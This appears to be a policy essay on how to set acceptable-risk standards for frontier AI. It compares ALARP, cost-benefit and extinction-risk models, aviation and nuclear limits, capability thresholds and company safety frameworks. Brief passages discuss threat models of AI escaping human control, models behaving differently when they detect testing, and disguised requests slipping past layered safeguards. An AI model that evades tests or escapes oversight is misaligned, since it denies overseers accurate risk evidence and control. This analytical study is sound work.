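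The most serious objection they consider is that a reasonableness standard requires engineers to make value judgements that judges find difficult, while working for companies that profit from a lenient answer. They propose that a regulator with political legitimacy issue detailed guidance, and that the people affected have a say. That seems right, but it means their case depends on having such a regulator. ALARP works in Britain partly because an inspector can reject the operator's calculation, and without that check the test would come close to self-regulation.

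The European Parliament proposed that providers reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" and that the remaining risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The Council, which represents the member states, wanted risk management to cover only the risks "most likely to occur", which could exclude rare catastrophes. Article 9(5) of the final Act, adopted in 2024, keeps Parliament's phrase about technical feasibility but drops "reasonably", requiring that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable".

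Technical feasibility depends on what engineers can do, so a safeguard may be feasible even if it is ruinously expensive. A lawyer could still argue for considering cost, because EU law has a general principle of proportionality and somebody has to judge what is acceptable. But the Article contains no test of gross disproportion and does not specify who makes that judgement or by what measure.

### Pricing the further safeguard

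The hypothetical developer's extra safeguard halves a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 that 10,000 people will die. It prevents half an expected death a year for $40 million, or $80 million per death prevented. If preventing a death is valued at $13 million, the safeguard's yearly benefit is $6.5 million, about a sixth of its cost.

The safeguard fails a plain cost-benefit test because it costs more than its $6.5 million benefit. ALARP multiplies that benefit by a factor to set the most a developer must spend. With a factor of 3, the limit is $19.5 million, which is still less than the safeguard costs, so the developer doesn't have to adopt it. With a factor of 10, the limit is $65 million and the safeguard becomes compulsory.

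| Yearly risk before the safeguard | Cost per death prevented | Cost divided by benefit | Cost-benefit analysis | ALARP, factor of 3 | ALARP, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $800 million | 62 | Reject | Not required | Not required |
| 1 in 10,000 | $80 million | 6.2 | Reject | Not required | Required |
| 1 in 1,000 | $8 million | 0.6 | Adopt | Required | Required |

The risk estimate matters more here than the choice between the two standards. Across its range, the estimate changes the ratio a hundredfold, whereas the disproportion factor changes the limit at most tenfold. Under HSE's advice about uncertain inputs, the developer would have no compelling case for leaving the safeguard out, because the cost at the central estimate is only about twice the limit set by a factor of 3, and the risk could be ten times higher than that estimate.

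The higher factor also fits HSE's approach better. The event in the example is ten times as likely each year as HSE's explosion and would kill 500 times as many people. The tiny risk to each individual supports a lower factor, but *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which HSE wrote for its hazardous-installations inspectors, requires them to consider both individual and societal risk when judging gross disproportion.

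Whether to release the model at all is a separate question. Cost-benefit analysis easily justifies the release, since the yearly benefit is $2 billion and the expected deaths are valued at $13 million, or $130 million at the top of the range. A full analysis would also include injuries and economic damage. ALARP is mostly used to decide how to make an activity safer, rather than whether to allow it, unless the risk falls in the unacceptable region.

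The two standards also differ over delay. HSE counts only the costs that fall on the company, so when a company postpones a release to do more testing, the benefits the public loses in the meantime do not count against the testing. A cost-benefit analysis would include them. HSE also does not expect a railway operator to consider whether higher fares would push passengers to drive, which is more dangerous, because the operator cannot control how people travel. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could probably not refuse a safeguard by arguing that it would drive users to a riskier competitor.

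### When everyone is at risk

Multiplying deaths by a price per death gives absurd results if the event could kill everyone. At $10 million per death, the loss of all eight billion people would be valued at $80 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, therefore compares the potential gains and losses from AI in terms of well-being.

In the simplest version of the model, as the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2025) summarises a talk by Jones, a planner chooses how many years to use AI. Each year of use makes people richer but carries a risk of extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the well-being, or utility, that people get from their consumption:

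$$U(T) = e^{-\delta T}\, u\!\left(c_0 e^{gT}\right)$$

Here *T* is the number of years of use, *δ* the yearly risk of extinction, *g* the growth rate that AI brings and *c*<sub>0</sub> present consumption. The planner should stop when the gain from another year no longer outweighs the risk, which happens when

$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar adds less to their well-being and they would lose more by dying. Jones puts this value at about 6 today. With growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, the right side is 10, so the planner uses AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

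How long this takes depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists describe with a parameter, *γ*. If *γ* is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If *γ* is 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was.

| *γ* | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction accepted |
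|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

A planner who is certain of both the growth rate and the risk would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction under one assumption and a 2% chance under another. When *γ* is 1, well-being has no upper limit, so enough growth can make up for almost any risk. When *γ* is 2, on a scale where present well-being is 6, even unlimited wealth could raise it only to 7, which would not justify a chance of extinction greater than 1 in 7.

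The result is just as sensitive to the risk. If *δ* is 2% a year, the right side of the condition falls to 5, which is below today's value of 6, so the planner never uses the AI, whatever *γ* is.

The model is deliberately simple, assuming that the danger ends when people stop using AI, that everybody shares the gains and that the welfare of future generations does not count. Jones finds an important exception to the caution that a high *γ* implies. If AI produces medical advances that greatly reduce mortality, people gain years of life, and additional years do not lose value the way additional consumption does. Someone with 40 years left to live who cared only about the expected number of years would accept up to a 50% risk of immediate death for a treatment that otherwise doubled those years to 80. Whether AI would bring such treatments is a guess, but the level of acceptable risk depends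 heavily on it.

### Later estimates

Economists have since calculated both higher and lower limits on acceptable risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, considers a one-time risk of extinction when AI takes over. It assumes growth of 30% a year, a 3% discount rate and a *γ* of 1.5, and finds that a benevolent planner should develop the technology only if that risk is below 0.28%. This planner is far more cautious than Jones's is with logarithmic utility, even though the assumed growth is three times as high. Nobody has observed how people value consumption 55 times today's level, so it is hard to determine from evidence which utility curve is right.

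Jones reaches a firmer conclusion about safety spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so he calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even with no value placed on future generations. For comparison, he estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

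*The Economics of p(doom)* arrives at an even larger figure. Using the low estimates of the probability of catastrophe that it attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the planner would still give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk. This assumes that the money would remove the risk, but nobody knows how to do that. Jones's calculation, by contrast, varies how effective the spending is.

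*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) observes that this literature assumes a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would harm people, without examining its incentives to harm or help them. It also cites research in which faster technological development leaves existential risk the same or lower, because it can bring safety sooner. If that is right, models should not treat *δ* as a fixed risk for every year of AI use.

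Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, included results on when to pause AI. According to a correction in August 2025, the code had settled on solutions that were only locally best, and the repaired code found that a pause was optimal in some further cases. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), on how to pace AI development, cites a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers timing for people who are already alive. Waiting costs them money, and if a superintelligence could cure diseases that will otherwise kill them, it also means that more of them die. Counting future generations as well makes extinction a much greater loss and gives less reason to hurry.

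### Gains for some and losses for others

A cost-benefit analysis adds up everybody's gains and losses, so the hypothetical deployment would pass even if all of the $2 billion went to the developer's owners and customers and none of the 10,000 people killed had ever used the model. Many people would call that unfair however large the net benefit, and one of van de Poel's principles requires that taking a risk work to the advantage of the person exposed to it.

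One reply is that fairness should be judged across all decisions together. A person who loses from one project gains from many others, so consistently following the rule makes nearly everyone better off. This is plausible for roads and medicines within a single country. It is much less plausible for a villager abroad who could be exposed to a released pathogen but gets little from the AI industry.

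Another reply is that those who gain could afford to compensate those who lose, though the analysis does not require them to do so. Actual compensation would help injured survivors and bereaved families, but not the people killed.

ALARP offers some protection through its ceiling on individual risk and its higher disproportion factor for serious danger to the public. The ceiling was a response to concentrated danger, such as that faced by a family living beside a refinery. A frontier model spreads a very small risk over an enormous number of people, so no individual's risk comes near the ceiling. For these models, ALARP therefore improves on plain cost-benefit analysis less than it first appears to. Its defenders have to rely on the disproportion factor, and nobody has agreed on a value for AI.

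### Whether extinction can have a price

The value usually placed on preventing a death is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. Critics can fairly object that this value is meaningless when applied to human extinction, because no one would be left to enjoy the money saved and the loss would include everyone who might have lived later. HSE routinely uses cost-benefit analysis, but it accepts that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely.

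Defenders reply that policymakers face the trade-off even if they refuse to put a value on humanity. If no benefit could justify any increase in the probability of extinction, almost any powerful technology would be impermissible, because someone can usually describe an unlikely way it could lead to disaster. Policymakers who find that unworkable will accept some risk anyway, and they will do so arbitrarily unless they explicitly compare the risks with the benefits. Jones's first model also doesn't require a value for humanity as a whole, only a judgement about how much better life could become.

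This is a good answer to the claim that the comparison is meaningless, but a weaker defence of using the comparison to decide whether to deploy. A developer that wanted to proceed could choose logarithmic utility and optimistic medical assumptions, one that wanted to stop could choose a *γ* of 3, and neither would have made an obvious error. The calculations support spending more on safety much more firmly, because that conclusion holds for most of the values Jones tries and does not depend on the welfare of future generations.

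## Fixed limits on risk and on capability

A fixed limit rules out an activity once its risk passes a stated level, regardless of its benefits. A developer using cost-benefit analysis can justify either deploying a model or withholding it by choosing its assumptions about growth and utility. A limit set beforehand by someone else removes that choice. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have used fixed limits for decades, and most proposals for frontier AI borrow from those limits. But those regulators can estimate the risks they limit far better than anyone can estimate the risk from a frontier model.

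### Aircraft and nuclear plants

The best-known figure comes from civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. This is narrower than it sounds. In FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American regulator's guidance to aircraft makers, the figure applies to each "failure condition", meaning a particular way in which the aircraft's systems can fail, and not to the aircraft as a whole. The permitted frequency falls as the effects get worse:

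| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest permitted frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

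The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the one-in-a-billion limit to a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and each gets an equal share of that risk, the limit for each is one accident in a billion hours.

A risk limit for an AI model would likewise need to be divided among types of harm, because one model can contribute to cyberattacks, biological attacks and other harms at once. Koessler and colleagues point out that the fewer scenarios a limit covers, the stricter it should be. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the previous total of 90.

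In addition to the one-in-a-billion limit, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. It rejects a design that meets the limit on paper if experience indicates that such a failure can occur. For some equipment, the FAA does not use probabilities. The value of emergency exits and emergency lighting depends on how an evacuation unfolds, which varies too much to calculate, so the agency requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

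Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) generally uses two figures, a basic level and a much stricter objective. For the yearly risk of death to a member of the public, these are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million, the same as HSE's general boundaries. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) adds a target for accidents that kill 100 people or more, with a basic level of 1 in 100,000 a year for a whole site and an objective of 1 in 10 million.

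Most of those deaths would come from very small doses of radiation to a very large population, so the total depends on whom the analyst counts and for how long. ONR counts deaths over 100 years, but only in the United Kingdom. A limit for AI would need similar rules. Koessler and colleagues suggest that it may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because developers sell their services globally. They also note that a 12-month period would suit the business cycle but miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

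Under ONR's rules, operators also cannot justify a period of high risk solely by saying that it will be short, and their safety cases should not rely solely on averaging the risk over a longer period. Under the same rules, an AI developer could not justify releasing a model a few weeks before its monitoring was ready solely by citing the average risk over the year.

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and find that a government agency commonly defines the acceptable risk and the company has to show that its product stays within it. In the United States, nuclear operators have to keep the chance of damage to the reactor core below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Core damage may not kill anyone, but it is a step towards harm, and engineers can estimate its frequency more confidently than they can estimate deaths.

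According to Koessler and colleagues, few regulators based these precise figures on a systematic analysis of costs and benefits, and most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Shipping regulators did carry out such an analysis. They took the ratio of benefits to deaths in aviation, using company revenue to measure benefits, and applied it to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because a scientific advance can be worth much more to the public than it earns for the developer.

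### Extending a limit to 10,000 deaths

HSE regards the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit draws on the risk society had been prepared to tolerate around the refineries and gas terminals of Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary.

The event in the invented deployment would kill 10,000 people, far more than 50. Safety engineers deal with different sizes of accident by drawing a frequency-severity line, usually called an F-N line, on a chart of the number of deaths *N* against the frequency *F* of accidents that kill at least that many. The simplest line lets the permitted frequency fall in proportion to the number of deaths:

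$$F(10{,}000) = \frac{1}{5{,}000} \times \frac{50}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The limit is therefore 1 in a million per year. The hypothetical deployment's risk is 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the limit, and even the lowest plausible estimate is 10 times the limit. The further safeguard would halve the risk, to 50 times the limit. The model's $2 billion in yearly benefits and the cost of the safeguard don't affect whether the deployment is acceptable under this limit.

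Extending HSE's benchmark to larger disasters in proportion to the number of deaths is a convention. The benchmark concerns 50 deaths at a single industrial site and does not determine the right frequency for an event 200 times as deadly. The Netherlands has used a steeper line for industrial sites, with the permitted frequency falling a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths. That slope reflects a special aversion to large disasters. Under the proportional line, one event that kills 10,000 people counts as no worse than 200 equally unlikely events that kill 50 each.

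The starting point matters as much as the slope. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found a British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the transport of dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. Several defensible choices lead to very different limits for the invented deployment:

| Starting point | Slope of the line | Yearly limit at 10,000 deaths | How far the deployment exceeds it |
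|---|---|---|---|
| British transport of dangerous substances | Proportional | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times |
| HSE benchmark | Proportional | 1 in 1 million | 100 times |
| ONR level for nuclear sites | Proportional | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 times |
| HSE benchmark | Steeper (Dutch) | 1 in 200 million | 20,000 times |

The central estimate exceeds all four limits, so we can be more confident in the verdict than in any one limit. The verdict could still change if the regulator limited only the risk to each individual, because HSE's scheme would class that risk as broadly acceptable.

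The developer could still deploy the model after it fails the test, but would first have to cut the risk by 99%, which takes seven halvings. If each cost $40 million a year, as the first one does, the total would be $280 million a year, and the model would still be worth far more than its safeguards cost. This optimistically assumes that each new measure works as well as the last, but it shows why defenders of fixed limits see them as an incentive to improve safeguards as well as a prohibition.

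Deciding what the limit should apply to is harder. HSE's benchmark is for one site, and any one town has few refineries nearby. But if 20 developers each released a model that just met a limit of 1 in a million, the public would face a combined risk of up to 1 in 50,000 a year. A regulator would have to decide whether to limit each model, each company or the whole industry, and if it chose the industry, how to share out the allowance.

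### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

The limits described so far are risk thresholds, stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which require safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Capability thresholds relate to risk thresholds roughly as limits on core damage relate to limits on deaths at a nuclear plant.

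Capability thresholds are popular because developers can test whether a model has reached them. But capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. The risk from a given ability also depends on how many people want to misuse it, what resources they have, whether they can access the model and how well society can defend itself. Companies seem to have set their thresholds mainly by asking whether an ability could lead to disaster, not how likely that was. The resulting thresholds can be too strict. They can also be inconsistent, with one allowing a much higher risk from cyberattacks than another allows from biological weapons.

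They propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. A company or regulator would first choose the risk threshold. It would then build a risk model, which traces how an ability could lead to harm, to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold without further safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold.

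Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to build a weapon that would kill 10,000 people, and that the limit is 1 in a million a year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 10 million. If safeguards prevent 99 of every 100 groups from getting useful help, the model without safeguards may raise a group's chance by up to 1 in 100,000. The capability threshold is the test result at which experts think the model without safeguards would exceed that figure. A model beyond the threshold would need stronger safeguards or have to stay unreleased.

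Because every step in that calculation is uncertain, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. If a model crossed one, the company might have to carry out more thorough tests, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. A company might also leave a capability threshold unchanged, despite an estimate that the threshold allowed too much risk, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability brought large benefits.

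This is sensible given the state of the evidence, but it loses part of the benefit of a fixed limit. If a company can set the threshold aside after seeing the result, it can again judge its finished model by a rule that suits it. Giving a regulator a veto would preserve more of the benefit than requiring the company to notify its own board.

They also consider the objection that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has countless uses that its maker can neither foresee nor be responsible for. They reply that a threshold could apply only to large-scale harm from single events, particularly where no other company between the developer and the harm could be held accountable. Such a threshold would exclude job losses caused by AI, for example, but include an attack that a criminal carries out with the model's help.

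### What the safety frameworks commit developers to

When a safety framework sets a capability threshold, the developer names a dangerous ability, tests for it, and promises to have certain safeguards in place if the model has it. Under stricter frameworks, the developer also promises to stop if it cannot provide those safeguards.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes how much capability thresholds vary between companies. OpenAI has two tiers, "High" and "Critical", and commits to halting further development at the critical one. One of its thresholds for AI self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent, such as an automated attack that takes over a fully patched corporate network, and works back to the capabilities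 that would make them possible. Google DeepMind pairs its thresholds with graded levels of security against model theft.

The study scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are due in large part to companies not using known methods.

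The frameworks scored particularly badly on risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No company gave both a severity of harm and a probability. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what chance of it would be too high. xAI gives a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage for certain kinds of misuse, but no equivalent for loss of control. Google DeepMind explicitly declines to attach acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned models.

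Without a probability, nobody can check whether a threshold is set at the right level. Stelling and colleagues found no company that showed in advance that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. None gave a proper measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Almost none described seeking outside advice or public input on how much risk to accept.

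Companies can also easily change the thresholds. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. Other frameworks let a company relax its safeguards when rivals have weaker ones.

These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company would score well for an excellent document it ignored and badly for a terse one that left out its careful practices. The graders also had to use judgement, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, which came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that they had assessed. Still, a written framework is supposed to let outsiders hold the company to a standard, which they can't do if the text doesn't state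 one.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses more than the frameworks, including safety research and the documentation of individual models. It ranks some companies differently, placing Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues rate Meta slightly higher. Its grades are just as harsh on the most extreme risks. In the December 2025 edition, no company received more than a D for existential safety, the category that covers plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people.

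### Limits on the risk of extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was a reviewer for that index. He called for proof that companies can keep the yearly risk of losing control of AI to 1 in 100 million, which he described as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. He said companies instead concede that the risk could be one in ten or even one in three, and can neither justify nor improve those numbers.

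He argues that society should not accept a greater chance of losing control of its future than it accepts of a reactor accident. Under his limit, the chance of losing control within a century would be about 1 in a million. This is lenient by the standard of the frequency-severity line, though many people in the industry would call it impossibly strict. Extended proportionally from HSE's 50 deaths to the loss of eight billion people, the line permits a frequency of about 1 in 800 billion a year, which is 8,000 times stricter than Russell's limit. Few people would trust a line extended that far, but it does suggest that his limit is not unusually cautious.

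Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. According to the writer Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, told her that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. The physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to make a comparable calculation of the probability that they will lose control of a highly advanced system. This would be harder for AI developers, because they have no theory of when a very capable system will stay under control, whereas the physicists could use a theory of nuclear reactions to rule out ignition.

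A limit of 1 in 100 million would therefore act as a ban for now, because no developer could show that it had met it. Russell's supporters can reply that if developers cannot tell from the evidence whether the risk is 1 in 100 million or 1 in 10, that is a strong reason not to proceed. This reply is persuasive for systems that might plausibly escape control. It is weaker for today's ordinary releases, though developers could not prove such a small risk for most of those either. A regulator would need a way to tell which systems the limit covers.

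### The problem of measurement

The central objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can measure the quantity they limit. Part of the difficulty is simple statistics. Suppose that a developer runs *n* independent trials of a model under realistic conditions and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate still compatible with the record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

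$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the developer can say only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. The next 1,000 real attempts at misuse could still include three failures. To show a rate below 1 in a million, the developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure.

A computer can send a model 3 million dangerous requests quite cheaply, but they would not be representative of real attacks, because real attackers invent new methods, share the ones that work and try again after a failure. Some models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The limit on the hypothetical deployment is also a rate per year, not per request, so testing it directly would take 3 million years of deployment.

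Aircraft makers show that a failure rate is as low as one in a billion by measuring how often individual parts fail and calculating how often several would fail together, rather than by flying for 3 billion hours. In one of the FAA's worked examples, one failure has a probability of 2.5 in 100,000 and another 1 in 100,000, so the probability of both is 2.5 in 10 billion. This calculation assumes the failures are independent, so the FAA expects manufacturers to look for common causes, such as a fire or a maintenance error that disables both parts.

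AI developers also use several layers of protection, including training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. Multiplying the layers' failure rates would give an equally reassuring number, but with much less justification. The same disguised request may get past both the model and the filter, particularly if they were trained on similar data. Misuse, unlike metal fatigue, also involves an opponent, who after defeating one layer will look for a way past the next.

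Experiments with people avoid some of these problems but are slow and expensive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the first large randomised trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the investigators assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. The main measure, chosen beforehand, was the share of participants who completed the core tasks.

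Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI did so, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it. A rough 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher, so the trial does not rule out that the models nearly doubled the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In a later analysis of the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

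The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks. A developer that had feared a tenfold improvement could reasonably worry less about those models. But the trial cannot show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, let alone 1 in a million. That risk depends on a few determined people, who may have more skill and time than the volunteers, and whose chances of success the models might raise by a fraction of a percentage point. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 1.1% would take about 160,000 participants in each group, and newer models would need a new trial.

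### Estimates by experts

When risk assessors can't measure a risk, they ask experts, but experts disagree widely about AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, though the answers varied with the wording of the question.

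In 2025 the institute asked a more useful question about biological risk, because it covered yearly rates and specific abilities. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if developers also protected their models and suppliers screened orders for synthetic DNA.

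A very uncertain estimate can still be clear enough to compare with a limit. The two forecasts of extinction, spread evenly over the years to 2100, come to roughly 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 a year. Even the lower one is about 5,000 times Russell's limit, so AI as a whole exceeds the limit on either forecast, despite the eightfold disagreement between the groups. The hundredfold range for the invented deployment also lies entirely above its limit of 1 in a million. Uncertainty matters most when the range includes the limit, as this one would if the limit were 1 in 10,000.

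Critics can answer that these figures are opinions, however many people hold them. Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, and a forecaster who is good at elections may have no insight into events that have never occurred. A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk into stages, such as planning an attack and acquiring the materials, and asking separate assessors about each, so that none of them controls the result. This makes manipulation harder, but a bias the assessors share can compound across the stages. If five assessors each put their stage at half its true probability, the combined estimate is 32 times too low.

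The best reply in favour of numbers is that a developer implicitly assumes one even when it decides without stating it. Suppose the developer in the example refuses to estimate the risk but rejects the further safeguard as too expensive. If preventing a death is valued at $13 million, a plain comparison of cost and benefit supports that decision only if the yearly risk is below about 1 in 1,600. The developer has therefore assumed that the risk is below that figure, and writing the assumption down would at least let an outsider ask for the evidence.

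This reply shows only that the developer's decision commits it to an upper bound on the risk, not that the developer knows the risk. A bound of 1 in 1,600 is also much easier to support than one of 1 in a million. Numbers are therefore most useful for identifying a decision's assumptions, and least reliable as proof that a model meets a very strict limit. For the foreseeable future, a regulator that wanted to enforce such a limit would have to do so largely through capability thresholds and required safeguards, much as the FAA does with emergency exits.

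## Standards that compare a model with what is already available

A developer that cannot measure the absolute risk from its model may still be able to measure whether the model helps an attacker more than the alternatives do. Comparative standards rely on this. They consider only marginal risk, measured against a chosen baseline:

$$\text{marginal risk} = R_{\text{with the model}} - R_{\text{baseline}}$$

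Here *R* is the probability of the harm over some period, such as a year. People disagree about which baseline risk to subtract.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose that groups of 1,000 novices attempt a dangerous laboratory task, each group with a different kind of help, and that 60 people succeed with a developer's new model. The other invented results are:

| Help available | Successes per 1,000 | What the new model adds |
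|---|---|---|
| Books and colleagues only | 10 | 50 |
| Internet search | 40 | 20 |
| The developer's previous model | 50 | 10 |
| Rivals' current models | 58 | 2 |

If a rule forbade any release that added more than 5 successes per 1,000, the new model would fail against three of these baselines and pass against the last.

The baselines suit different decisions. A comparison with books or internet search measures how much AI adds to the danger, which matters to a government deciding whether to regulate AI. A comparison with the developer's previous model measures the effect of an upgrade. Only a comparison with rivals' models estimates what would change if this one company withheld its model.

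In practice, researchers often use a baseline without AI. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) defines marginal risk as the threats that frontier AI introduces or amplifies beyond traditional attack methods, and looks for them at each of the seven steps of a cyberattack. It also examines whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, so marginal risk could in principle be negative. The laboratory trial with 153 novices likewise compared AI models with the internet alone. Its result is relevant to whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build, but it cannot show whether one company's model adds anything to what another company's model already provides.

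Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, and total risk for new ones, such as an AI system that escapes human control. They want developers to state marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They are also unsure whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether it should include the developer's own.

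A model also belongs in the baseline only if an attacker can use it to cause harm. A rival's model may score just as well on tests of dangerous knowledge but refuse nearly all dangerous requests, or be available only to vetted customers. An attacker can't use such a model as a substitute, so a developer that compares only test scores will underestimate how much risk its own release adds.

### Why availability matters

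If an equivalent model really is available, withholding a new one prevents little harm. Attackers can use the other model, while honest customers lose whatever the new one would have done better. This is a good reason to consider substitutes, since a safety policy that ignored them could deny customers large benefits while barely reducing harm.

The argument comes up most often with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It therefore recommends the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring only for open models that exceed the closed models at the frontier. Open models that match the frontier would need standardised evaluations, and those well below it could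 have simpler checks.

But most current evaluations do not systematically compare open models with such baselines, according to the same framework. A comparison on the day of release also does not establish how much harm may follow, particularly for open weights, because a company cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. If its rivals later improve their safeguards, the open model may become the easiest one to misuse, even though it has not changed.

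The substitution argument also applies mainly to misuse. An attacker needs only one capable model, so a second may add little risk. A developer cannot use the argument to excuse the risk that its model escapes its control, because that risk does not fall when another company runs a similar model. If two such models each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 2 in 1,000.

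A careful developer may lose influence if it falls behind, which gives companies another reason to keep up with competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company adopts a responsible practice and market pressure leads others to copy it. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. He thinks this influence works better for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

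In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

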